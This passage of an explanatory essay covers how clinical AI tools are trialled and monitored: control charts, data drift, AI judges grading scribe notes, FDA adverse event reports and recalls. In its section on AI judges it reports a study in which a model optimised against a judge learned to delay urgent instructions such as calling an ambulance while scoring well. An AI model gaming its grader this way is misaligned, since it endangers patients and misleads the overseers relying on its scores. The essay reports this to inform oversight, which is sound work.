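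One death in the first Penda study shows a kind of failure that could not happen without software. An infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The clinician may never have seen them, because the tool did not yet display red alerts reliably. Korom and colleagues learned of this by reviewing the case. It was not apparent from the average error rates.

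An average can hide rare benefits just as easily. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who credited AI Consult with making her check an infant more carefully. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that she believes she would otherwise have missed. Even a trial with thousands of patients might include only a few such children, and a missed heart defect would count as a treatment failure only if it was discovered within 14 days.

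### Testing software that keeps changing

By the time a trial's results are published, the software has often changed. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, followed them for two years to count interval cancers, and published its main result in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rules, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. Version 2.1 was no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7.

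That is reassuring evidence about the software, but a study of past mammograms cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. If they know the software has improved, they might trust a low score more and examine the mammogram less carefully.

The gap is wider for tools that use general-purpose language models. Penda designed AI Consult to make GPT-4o easy to replace with another model, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer version of COMPOSER that uses a language model to help with uncertain cases, so the earlier mortality estimate does not apply directly to it.

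Hospitals could respond by randomising how they introduce software. They often switch on new tools gradually, and choosing the order by lottery turns the rollout into a stepped-wedge trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for such a trial of a cardiac arrest alert at several Korean hospitals. Hospitals could also randomise the rollout of each major update, with some wards keeping the old version for a while.

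Randomised trials can be too slow to keep up with model updates. SCREEN's schedule was ten periods of two months, and a developer who updates a model every three months would release six new versions in that time. Trials also need many patients to detect modest effects on rare outcomes such as death and hospital admission. Agweyu and colleagues report that this would take more than 100,000 patients, and they did not extend their trial. Routine records can supply such numbers. The first Penda study collected about 40,000 visits in 11 weeks under the clinics' general consent form, so it could have reached 100,000 visits in about six months. But it had follow-up information from fewer than 40% of patients, while the second trial, which enrolled patients individually and called them repeatedly, lost about 1% to follow-up.

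The ethical problem with hiding alerts arose in the first Penda study, where the tool ran silently for the comparison group so that researchers could see what it would have advised. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, died after the tool generated several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Nobody knew at the time whether the tool helped patients, and the second trial did not settle this. Withholding alerts at random is easiest to defend when a hospital could not have given every ward the software at once.

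## Routine monitoring in hospitals

The hospital goes on using the software after a trial ends. Once every ward has the alert, there is no comparison group, so the hospital has to rely on post-deployment monitoring, the continuing measurement of a system's performance in real use. Staff choose a measure, establish the truth about enough cases, and set a threshold for raising an alarm. They also need to decide in advance who will investigate an alarm and who may switch the tool off.

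### Choosing a measure and labelling cases

Hospitals have little guidance on what to measure. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 publications, found only one guideline. Most publications used familiar measures such as sensitivity and predictive value, and few gave reasons for choosing them.

The choice matters because some measures can change even when the software does not. Predictive value, for example, rises when the disease becomes more common. If a bad flu season raised the share of the imaginary hospital's patients with sepsis from 2% to 3%, the predictive value would rise from 23% to 28% even if the alert now missed 50% of cases instead of 40%. A hospital that tracked only predictive value would conclude that the alert had improved.

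The miss rate avoids this problem but is harder to measure. Staff examine the patients who trigger alerts, so they soon learn which alerts were correct. The misses are among the 9,488 patients without an alert. Only 80 of these patients had sepsis, so a reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen records from this group would find about four cases. A hospital can save time by starting from the diagnoses and antibiotic orders already in its records. But these omit patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, and successful treatment can still make a correct alert look false.

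Reviewers should not know what the software concluded. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. A reviewer who knows that no alert appeared may also be too quick to agree that nothing was wrong.

### A worked control chart

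Suppose the hospital also uses software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It normally misses 5% of them, and the hospital wants to know if the miss rate has risen to 10%. If the hospital tests each month's results at the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm over twelve months is about 46%.

Sequential tests deal with this by combining the results into a running total that the hospital can check after every case. A common version is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. For each labelled case, the hospital takes the probability of that result at the bad miss rate, divides it by the probability at the normal rate, and adds the natural logarithm of the answer to the total:

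- A miss adds ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.693.
- A correct case adds ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054, so the total falls slightly.

One miss therefore outweighs twelve correct cases. The hospital resets the total to zero whenever it would drop below zero, so that a good year does not hide a later decline.

The hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, in this example 2.77. Four misses in a row are enough to reach it. The threshold is the logarithm of 16, so an alarm means the recent results are at least 16 times as probable at a 10% miss rate as at 5%. The 16 is the desired power (80%) divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm (5%), a ratio taken from an older method, the sequential probability ratio test.

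If the miss rate really is 10%, the total climbs by about 0.0207 per case on average. At that pace it reaches 2.77 after roughly 135 labelled cases. The same calculation works for other tools and other rates:

| Change to detect | Added for a failure | Subtracted for a correct case | Labelled cases to reach 2.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray software misses 10% of collapsed lungs, up from 5% | 0.693 | 0.054 | 135 |
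| Sepsis alert misses 50% of cases, up from 40% | 0.223 | 0.182 | 136 |
| Alert reads the wrong patient's results in 2 cases per 10,000, up from 1 | 0.693 | 0.0001 | 72,000 |

In the first two rows, only patients who have the disease count as cases. The imaginary hospital sees 200 patients with sepsis a year, so it would detect the alert's decline in about eight months. In the last row every patient counts, but the hospital would still take seven years to see 72,000 patients. By then the software would have read the wrong results for about 14 of them. The sequential chart is faster than a single test at the end of a fixed period, which needed 90,000 cases to detect the same doubling, but not by enough to make rare failures easy to find.

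The threshold also determines how often the hospital investigates a false alarm. At a threshold of 2.77, the X-ray chart produces one roughly every 1,100 cases, or every five or six years at 200 cases a year, which is tolerable. But a hospital with forty such charts, for different tools and groups of patients, would have about seven false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce that to less than one a year, but detecting a real doubling would then take about 240 cases instead of 135.

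There is no agreed standard for making this choice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists as open questions which measures should trigger action and how to audit a tool when labels are late or scarce. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US standards agency NIST that found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI in use.

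### The precedents of Bristol and Shipman

Statisticians had already faced this trade-off when they looked for ways to detect dangerous doctors. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary in England between 1991 and 1995 than a typical unit would have lost. Another inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a general practitioner near Manchester, had murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. In 2003 David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published retrospective sequential tests of the death records from both cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for monitoring AI.

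Death rates depend heavily on how ill the patients were, so a fair chart has to adjust for each patient's risk. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.68 to the total if the patient's predicted risk was 1%, and 0.43 if it was 30%. A survival subtracts 0.01 for the low-risk patient and 0.26 for the high-risk patient. A surgeon who takes on difficult operations should therefore not trigger an alarm merely because more of her patients die.

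A retrospective test is easier than real monitoring because the statistician already knows whose records to examine. If a health service kept a chart for each of 30,000 general practitioners, with a threshold so high that an innocent doctor would cross it only once a century on average, it would still have to investigate about 300 innocent doctors every year. Some would stand out because of factors the risk adjustment missed, such as caring for the residents of several nursing homes. An alarm is therefore very weak evidence of murder, though it can justify a closer look at a doctor's records.

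A high threshold is acceptable for detecting an extreme problem, such as Shipman's death rate, but less suitable for detecting software that has become somewhat worse. Unlike doctors, though, identical copies of the software work in many hospitals, so a hospital that gets an alarm can ask others with the same version whether their miss rates have risen too. A simultaneous rise at several hospitals is unlikely to be due to chance.

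### Warning signs that need no labels

Because labels are slow and expensive, hospitals also look for changes in the data that go into a model. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk as before. For example, a hospital opens a geriatric ward.
- In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but looks the same in those who have it.
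- In concept drift, the patients look the same but their characteristics now mean something different. If doctors start giving many patients a drug that masks fever, a normal temperature becomes less reassuring.

Software can detect covariate shift without using anyone's diagnosis. For instance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each age in two periods and measures the largest gap. With 10,000 patients in each period, a gap of about two percentage points is statistically significant.

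Because of that sensitivity, a shift in the inputs does not prove harm. If ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, a six-month rise in the average age would be statistically significant in samples of that size but would hardly affect a sepsis alert.

Dolin and colleagues propose two separate tests. The first checks whether the input data have changed. If they have, the hospital collects labels and tests whether performance has fallen by more than a limit it set beforehand, such as five percentage points of sensitivity. This reduces the labelling needed, but a hospital that collected labels only after the first test detected a change could miss concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes that can occur even when the inputs stay the same. The hospital should therefore keep labelling a small random sample even when nothing seems to have changed.

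Label-free monitoring is much better at detecting software that has stopped working. The imaginary hospital gets 512 alerts a year, or about 1.4 a day. If a faulty update stopped the alerts, three days without one would be suspicious, since that would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. If all 731 hospitals that use Epic's second sepsis model had the same alert rate, together they would average about 43 alerts an hour. A developer that counted them centrally could notice within an hour that they had stopped, long before anyone had established which patients had sepsis. Counting alerts can therefore reveal a rare, widespread failure that outcome data would reveal too late, but it would not show that the alert was firing for the wrong patients.

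### AI judges

Counting misses is harder when the software writes text. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and there is no single correct note to compare it with. Clinicians would struggle to check them all, since Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers and hospitals have therefore begun to use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria.

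A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the dangerous ones, just as a sepsis alert can have high overall accuracy and still miss cases of sepsis. If clinicians flag five of 100 notes for leaving out an instruction to seek emergency care, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with them on 95 and catches none of the five.

Judges seem to be bad at detecting omissions. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed, although they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Telling them to check for completeness did not help much. Performance partly recovered when the judge checked every fact in the transcript against the note. In a separate evaluation of paediatric advice, judges instructed to give a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers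 physicians had rated unsafe.

Small changes to a judge can also greatly change its results. In an audit of three commercial scribes, researchers changed only the judge's instructions, and the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A vendor can cause a similar shift by updating the model behind the judge without changing the product's name. If a hospital's monthly error count then doubles, the hospital will not know whether the scribe got worse or the judge got stricter.

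To tell these apart, the hospital has to monitor the judge too. It can keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have labelled and have the judge regrade them from time to time. The notes have not changed, so a lasting change in the grades suggests that the judge has. But the judge may grade these notes well and still grade notes about new kinds of patient badly, so clinicians must also review a random sample of recent notes, including ones the judge passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a CUSUM chart of how often the clinicians disagree with the judge.

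The random sample can easily miss rare errors. If 1 in 1,000 of the passed notes omits an important warning, clinicians who review 200 of them have only an 18% chance of finding one. Adding more judges may not help, because they can miss the same errors. In the paediatric evaluation, judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of judges agreed with the physicians no more than the best single judge did.

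The risk grows when a developer uses the judge's scores to improve the system, since the system may learn to make the errors that the judge overlooks. In one study of medical consultations, a model could score well by delaying the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and making up the lost points with extra advice. When researchers graded it against physicians' criteria withheld from training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from preprints, and that the study did not measure harm to patients. It is still a good reason not to rely only on the judge that guided a change to assess whether the change worked.

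### From an alarm to a decision

After an alarm, it makes sense to check the simplest explanations first. An engineer can quickly find out whether a link to the laboratory has broken. The hospital may have changed how it records diagnoses, in which case the labels have changed and the software may be fine. Its patients may also have become harder to diagnose. If nothing else explains the alarm, the hospital can label more cases to see whether the decline was due to chance.

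A hospital may be right to keep using a tool even after a real decline in its performance. If the sepsis alert's miss rate has risen from 40% to 50%, it still identifies 100 of the hospital's 200 sepsis patients each year. Without it, staff might recognise some of those patients later. Switching it off makes sense if staff have come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, or if false alarms take up so much time that other patients suffer. The decision therefore depends on what staff would do without the tool, which the control chart does not measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a similar point about judges that block unsafe outputs. Turning off a faulty judge may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should check the fallback before relying on it.

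Hospitals usually cannot repair the software themselves. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek article about research at Sweden's Karolinska Institute, most AI medical devices do not learn from new data after approval, so each improvement requires retraining and validation. In October 2026, Karolinska researchers published AEGIS, a framework for this process. It uses rules fixed in advance to determine whether each new version is approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review, or rejected. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so a hospital or developer could question it without waiting for a replacement.

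Someone also needs the authority to act, and Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety organisation ECRI, has urged hospitals to decide who has it before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three powers: to override the tool for one patient, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again. A nurse needs to be able to override the tool immediately, but the other two powers require someone who can see results from many patients.

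*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each tool have a named clinical owner and that an oversight group approve the measures, review schedule and incident-reporting process before the tool goes live. The hospital should keep its own record of which version is running, even if the vendor supplies the updates. Without that record, the hospital may be unable to tell whether a decline in performance began with an update.

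*Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study of US academic hospitals, some of which leave decisions about adopting models to one person, with no consistent requirements for evaluating them. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which responsibility for monitoring and correcting a system is unclear or exists only on paper. The American Medical Association's nonbinding framework for AI agents, released in October 2026, would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). On that principle, a doctor who cannot see a tool's miss rate or switch the tool off should carry little of the blame for a gradual decline in its performance.

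EU law will be more specific once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains. The organisations must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. If a hospital keeps them no longer than that, a slow-growing tumour that the software missed may be discovered only after the logs have been deleted.

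### How many hospitals check

The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals do not check a model's performance. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the developer's data. The model had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and performed substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to Cognizant, the FDA had not cleared the model, which hospitals used as decision-support software, so oversight was left to the hospitals.

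Such a large error should have been easy to detect. If a hospital had expected the model to miss 40% of cases and had set up a chart to test for a miss rate of 67%, the chart's running total would have reached 2.77 after about 19 patients with sepsis. The hard part was getting someone to label the cases and compare them with the alerts.

Epic's second version performs better than the first, so the 2021 result is mainly relevant to the organisations that were still using the first version in 2025.

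Surveys suggest that local checks of AI have become more common in hospitals. The American Hospital Association's 2023 survey asked about predictive AI for the first time, and 58% of US hospitals responded, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Researchers analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals. Among those with predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, the University of Minnesota reported. In 2024, 82% had evaluated them for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% carried out some evaluation or monitoring after launch, according to Healthcare Dive.

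These figures probably make monitoring look better than it is. Hospitals described their own practices, and those with good practices may have been more willing to respond. A hospital that checked a model once could answer yes to a question about evaluation, but a single check cannot detect drift. The increase from 2023 to 2024 may be partly due to differences in the questions.

More detailed research suggests that monitoring of AI tools is limited and inconsistent. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared AI for medical images in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. In May and June 2026, researchers interviewed 27 US health care leaders for a report described in TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*.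 Of the organisations that had bought AI tools from outside companies, 92% said they evaluated them. But some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fitted into staff's work, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. When they judged a tool's value, they mentioned efficiency more often than clinical outcomes.

Developers do not appear to make up for gaps in hospitals' monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some companies may monitor their products without documenting a plan, but hospitals cannot rely on monitoring they do not know about.

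The people who use the tools may have no formal role in monitoring them either. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tools after launch. The sample is small, and a paper about building a tool may leave out what happened later. The finding is weaker than the title's claim, but it suggests that researchers treat oversight after launch as a minor part of the work.

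### Who pays

The hospital does most of the work. If a clinician takes 15 minutes to label a case, a chart with 200 labelled cases a year requires 50 hours of clinician time, and forty such charts require 2,000 hours, about one full-time job. The hospital must also find the cases, maintain the data and investigate alarms.

Even wealthy hospitals find monitoring AI systems difficult. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* describes a comparison of six early-warning systems at Yale that took several days on a supercomputer. The products differed widely, but few hospitals could repeat the comparison. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

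Monitoring can find problems that staff have not noticed. The University of Pennsylvania's health system used a model to predict which cancer patients were likely to die, so that doctors would discuss their wishes with them in time. A routine check found that the model had become seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the research, told KFF Health News that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. By the time the check found the problem, many patients might have lost the chance to decide against chemotherapy.

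Monitoring is harder for small hospitals because they have fewer patients to label and often fewer experts to label them. A hospital with 20 sepsis patients a year would need almost seven years to collect the 135 or so cases that the imaginary hospital collects in eight months. Small hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. According to Healthcare Dive, only half of critical access hospitals, which are small and far from any other hospital, used it in 2024, compared with 80% of others.

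### Pooling hospital data

A shared monitoring system could spread the cost and collect a useful number of cases sooner. In December 2026, ECRI, a non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment, announced a contract with FDA to build one for AI-enabled medical devices (ECRI, 2026). It will recruit hospitals across the United States until March 2027, analyse 12 months of performance data from devices they use, and publish the results on a public website with dashboards. It will also test selected devices itself. FDA is paying, but Schabacker did not disclose the contract's value when he described it in November, according to Health Data Management.

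If 20 hospitals each supplied data on 10,000 patients in a year for the same device, they would have 200,000 cases. That would be enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 10,000, which takes about 72,000 cases. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 would take about 720,000, so it would probably go unnoticed. ECRI still has to define the performance measures that all the hospitals would use.

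The volunteer hospitals may not be typical, since those with good data and spare staff are more likely to join. FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, and these hospitals will use only some of them often enough to measure. The project also may not cover decision-support software that reaches hospitals without FDA clearance, as the first Epic sepsis model did.

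## Incident and adverse event reports

An adverse event report requires only that a person sees something go wrong and tells someone, whereas control charts and pooled hospital data depend on somebody labelling cases, most of them uneventful. In the United States, reports about medical devices go into FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. The public has had access to MAUDE since 1999, and FDA planned to make its contents available in a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, in 2026.

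### From the bedside to the database

Suppose a woman with sepsis comes to the imaginary hospital. She takes a drug that masks her fever, so the alert doesn't go off. Antibiotics start six hours late, and she dies.

The FDA will learn that an alert failed only if a patient's doctors notice, and when no alert appears, the screen looks the same whether the software is right or wrong. Doctors can also easily accept errors that appear on the screen, and then they have no reason to report them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

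Even if someone reviews the woman's death, they may blame a busy shift or her unusual symptoms. Sometimes nobody thinks of the problem as a fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical triage tool that emergency doctors ignore because they find it useless. The doctors are unlikely to complain to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on to the FDA.

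Staff who do suspect the software have to file a report, and hospital staff file few reports of any kind. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a 2012 government report, which estimated that hospitals' incident systems captured only 14% of the adverse events that a sample of Medicare patients suffered in October 2008. That figure is old and covers all harm, not just harm from devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 42% of health professionals were unaware of programmes that monitor adverse events involving devices.

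These losses multiply. Suppose staff recognise 20 of the alert's 80 misses a year as software errors and report 14% of those internally, and half of the internal reports eventually reach FDA. FDA would receive one or two reports a year. If training doubled the number of errors staff recognised, FDA would receive twice as many reports even though the alert had not changed. The count could also fall while the alert got worse, if staff grew used to its failures and stopped reporting them.

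### Late and bundled reports

Manufacturers send most adverse event reports to FDA on time, but many arrive late. MedTech Dive (2025), a trade news site, describes an analysis of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within the 30-day limit and 9.1%, or roughly 400,000, after more than 180 days. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that enforcement against a few companies could prevent many of them.

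Reporting delays matter more for software than for hip implants. If a developer updates a model every three months, a report that arrives after six months describes a version the developer has already replaced twice.

FDA's alternative summary reporting programme also let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets covering many events instead of individual reports. Companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, and for years only FDA could see the records. The agency ended the programme in 2019 and has since published the old reports. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that FDA continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public.

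Alyssa Zhou of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues examined the newer summary reports in The BMJ in October 2026. Their study covered devices of all kinds, not just those with AI. According to HealthDay (2026), manufacturers filed 6,308 summary reports between July 2019 and June 2025, containing 159,503 adverse events, or about 25 each. The number of reports filed per year rose from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024. Devices in FDA's highest risk class accounted for 91% of the events.

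The summaries often lacked the information an investigator would need most. In 57% of them, the manufacturer recorded an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. 55% missed the 30-day deadline. In 423 reports, the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events when there were more, which left 11,902 events out of the stated totals.

Bundling reports is tolerable when FDA already understands the fault, and it saves both sides work. But it is a poor way to learn about a new fault, because a single spreadsheet line is too short to record what a model displayed and why a doctor believed it.

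### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues were the first to systematically assess MAUDE's records on AI devices. They matched FDA's lists of AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 to reports from the same years, which gave them 823 devices and 943 reports. FDA receives that many reports about all devices in about four hours.

Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. A bioMérieux laboratory machine that identifies microbes had 319, mostly about misidentified organisms, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home with a phone app, had 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports. Their table does not support that figure, because its four largest product categories contain only 776 reports, or 82%. Either way, there are almost no reports about the great majority of AI devices.

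Without a denominator, the counts are not enough to rank the products by risk, or to show that the two products are dangerous or the others safe. The makers of the two products may be more diligent about reporting. Home users of a glucose monitor can also check a reading against another meter or against how they feel, while few patients can check a radiologist's software.

The reports also omit the circumstances in which the device was used. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which is especially useful for AI because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another with different patients. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. In several cases the manufacturer had asked the user for the missing information and received no reply.

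Reporters classified 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the Dario monitor, but it does not appear to have contributed to either death. In the first case, a woman called to report that her husband had died, and later made clear that the device was not involved. In the second, the family described many other health problems and gave no indication that the monitor had contributed.

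The record contains no death that anyone has shown an AI device to have caused. This offers little reassurance, because most such deaths would not reach MAUDE and nobody knows how often doctors have used the devices. The record also leaves out decision-support software that FDA does not regulate as a device, such as the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

Babic and colleagues regard some of the injury reports as misclassified too. In January 2019, a hospital patient tested negative for heart disease on a HeartFlow test. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a cardiac procedure. HeartFlow investigated and blamed one of the analysts involved in the test, not the software. Babic and colleagues conclude that "injury" was the wrong label, but the label seems defensible. FDA's rules count user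 error among the possible causes of a reportable event, and the patient received a false result whether a person or a program introduced the error. The weakness of the "injury" category is that it does not separate human errors from software errors, so a researcher who counts injuries cannot tell how many resulted from the AI.

FDA's more detailed problem codes do not solve this. None of the most common codes in FDA's counts for May to September 2026 refers to AI. The most common, for incorrect or imprecise results, had 161,618 entries and could cover both a worn-out glucose sensor and a model that misreads a scan. The code for computer software problems had 9,388 entries, and the code for cases where no appropriate term was available had 14,605.

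Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that, of 266 reports about machine-learning devices examined in an earlier study, 16% described harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. Near misses presumably happen more often than harm, so finding four times as many reports of harm suggests that people rarely report near misses.

### Why no single report reveals a miscalibrated model

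Better forms and faster reporting would still leave a gap, which Babic and colleagues illustrate with an example. A device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device has not necessarily made a mistake, because if the estimate is correct, one in five such patients will be healthy.

Now suppose the device gives each of 100 patients the same 80% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. If the estimates were right, about 80 would. The device is badly miscalibrated, but a perfectly calibrated device would also give 80% to some healthy patients, so a doctor who sees only one of the 70 healthy patients has no evidence of a fault to report.

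The fault would be obvious to anyone who saw the patients together. Ten would probably be enough, because if the true risk were 80%, the chance that three or fewer of them had the disease would be less than 1 in 1,000. But reports describe events one at a time, and people write them mainly when something has gone wrong.

Collecting the reports in one place does not fix this either. If doctors reported all 70 healthy patients, FDA would have the same 70 reports of a false prediction whether the device had given its 80% estimate to 100 patients or to 350. The estimate would be dangerously wrong in the first case, but in the second, 70 healthy patients would be exactly the number to expect.

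Drift and unequal performance between groups of patients are hard to report because both appear only across many cases. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed a model's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. They would also have manufacturers check whether a model treats similar patients alike, for example by comparing pairs of patients whose medically relevant details match. These updates would help FDA decide where to look. They would not measure how often a model is wrong, which still requires diagnoses from the hospitals, and a manufacturer cannot disclose a change in the patients that it has not noticed. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial that takes a similar view of medical devices in general. The editorial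 describes active surveillance based on data from routine care as essential and MAUDE as a useful addition to it.

### Recalls

A manufacturer that finds a serious enough fault may recall the device, which can mean correcting it or withdrawing it. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). Half of those recalls came within 15 months of authorisation.

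Ren and colleagues asked whether devices with little clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. They sorted the devices by whether public documents described a clinical performance study.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw difference is nearly threefold, but it shrinks after adjustment for other features of the devices. Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices with missing information, meaning that at any given time they were about 39% more likely to be recalled than otherwise similar devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data fit anything from a slightly lower risk of recall to more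 than triple the risk. Ren and colleagues treated an association as evidence of higher risk if the probability of a ratio above 1 was at least 80%, which is a lenient standard.

Part of the shrinkage comes from the method, which pulls weak associations towards zero because there were many features to test and only 43 recalls. Combining software with hardware was more strongly associated with recall. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that did so, against 2.1% of standalone software, and the estimated hazard ratio was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Some of the recalls of devices with hardware probably concerned batteries or wiring and had little to do with AI.

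The results weakly support the idea that untested devices fail more often. The idea is plausible on other grounds, but it will be hard to test while so few devices have good studies. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only 34 devices with a registered prospective trial, and three whose evaluations covered outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

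Ren and colleagues also checked which devices appeared in MAUDE or in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both had been recalled, so a device with warnings from two sources deserves attention. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The researchers matched records by product and company name and may have missed some. Even so, many recalls seem to have begun with something other than a public report, such as a manufacturer's own tests. A hospital that finds nothing about a device in MAUDE has therefore learned very little about its safety.

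### Incidents in which no alarm sounded

Outside medicine, nobody runs a comparable compulsory system for AI in general, so researchers collect incidents from news stories, court records and company statements. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 incidents that outsiders could verify and judged that 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitor raised an alarm and people discovered the failure only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later.

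One of Bajaj's examples is the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's answer with the policy, so the airline's software flagged no problem. Bajaj thinks that many of the silent failures were detectable in principle, but that the company had not installed the necessary check.

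The 53% is a rough figure. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could lie between about 37% and 68%. But one independent researcher selected them from public sources, and the larger collection of 50 that the paper also uses includes invented composites. Two of the paper's six categories of failure are silent by definition, which raises the share. Selection could bias it in either direction. Failures that an alarm caught within minutes are probably underrepresented, because companies rarely publicise them, and failures that nobody has discovered are missing. The incidents do show that AI systems can fail for a long time while every indicator looks normal.

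### What one report can do

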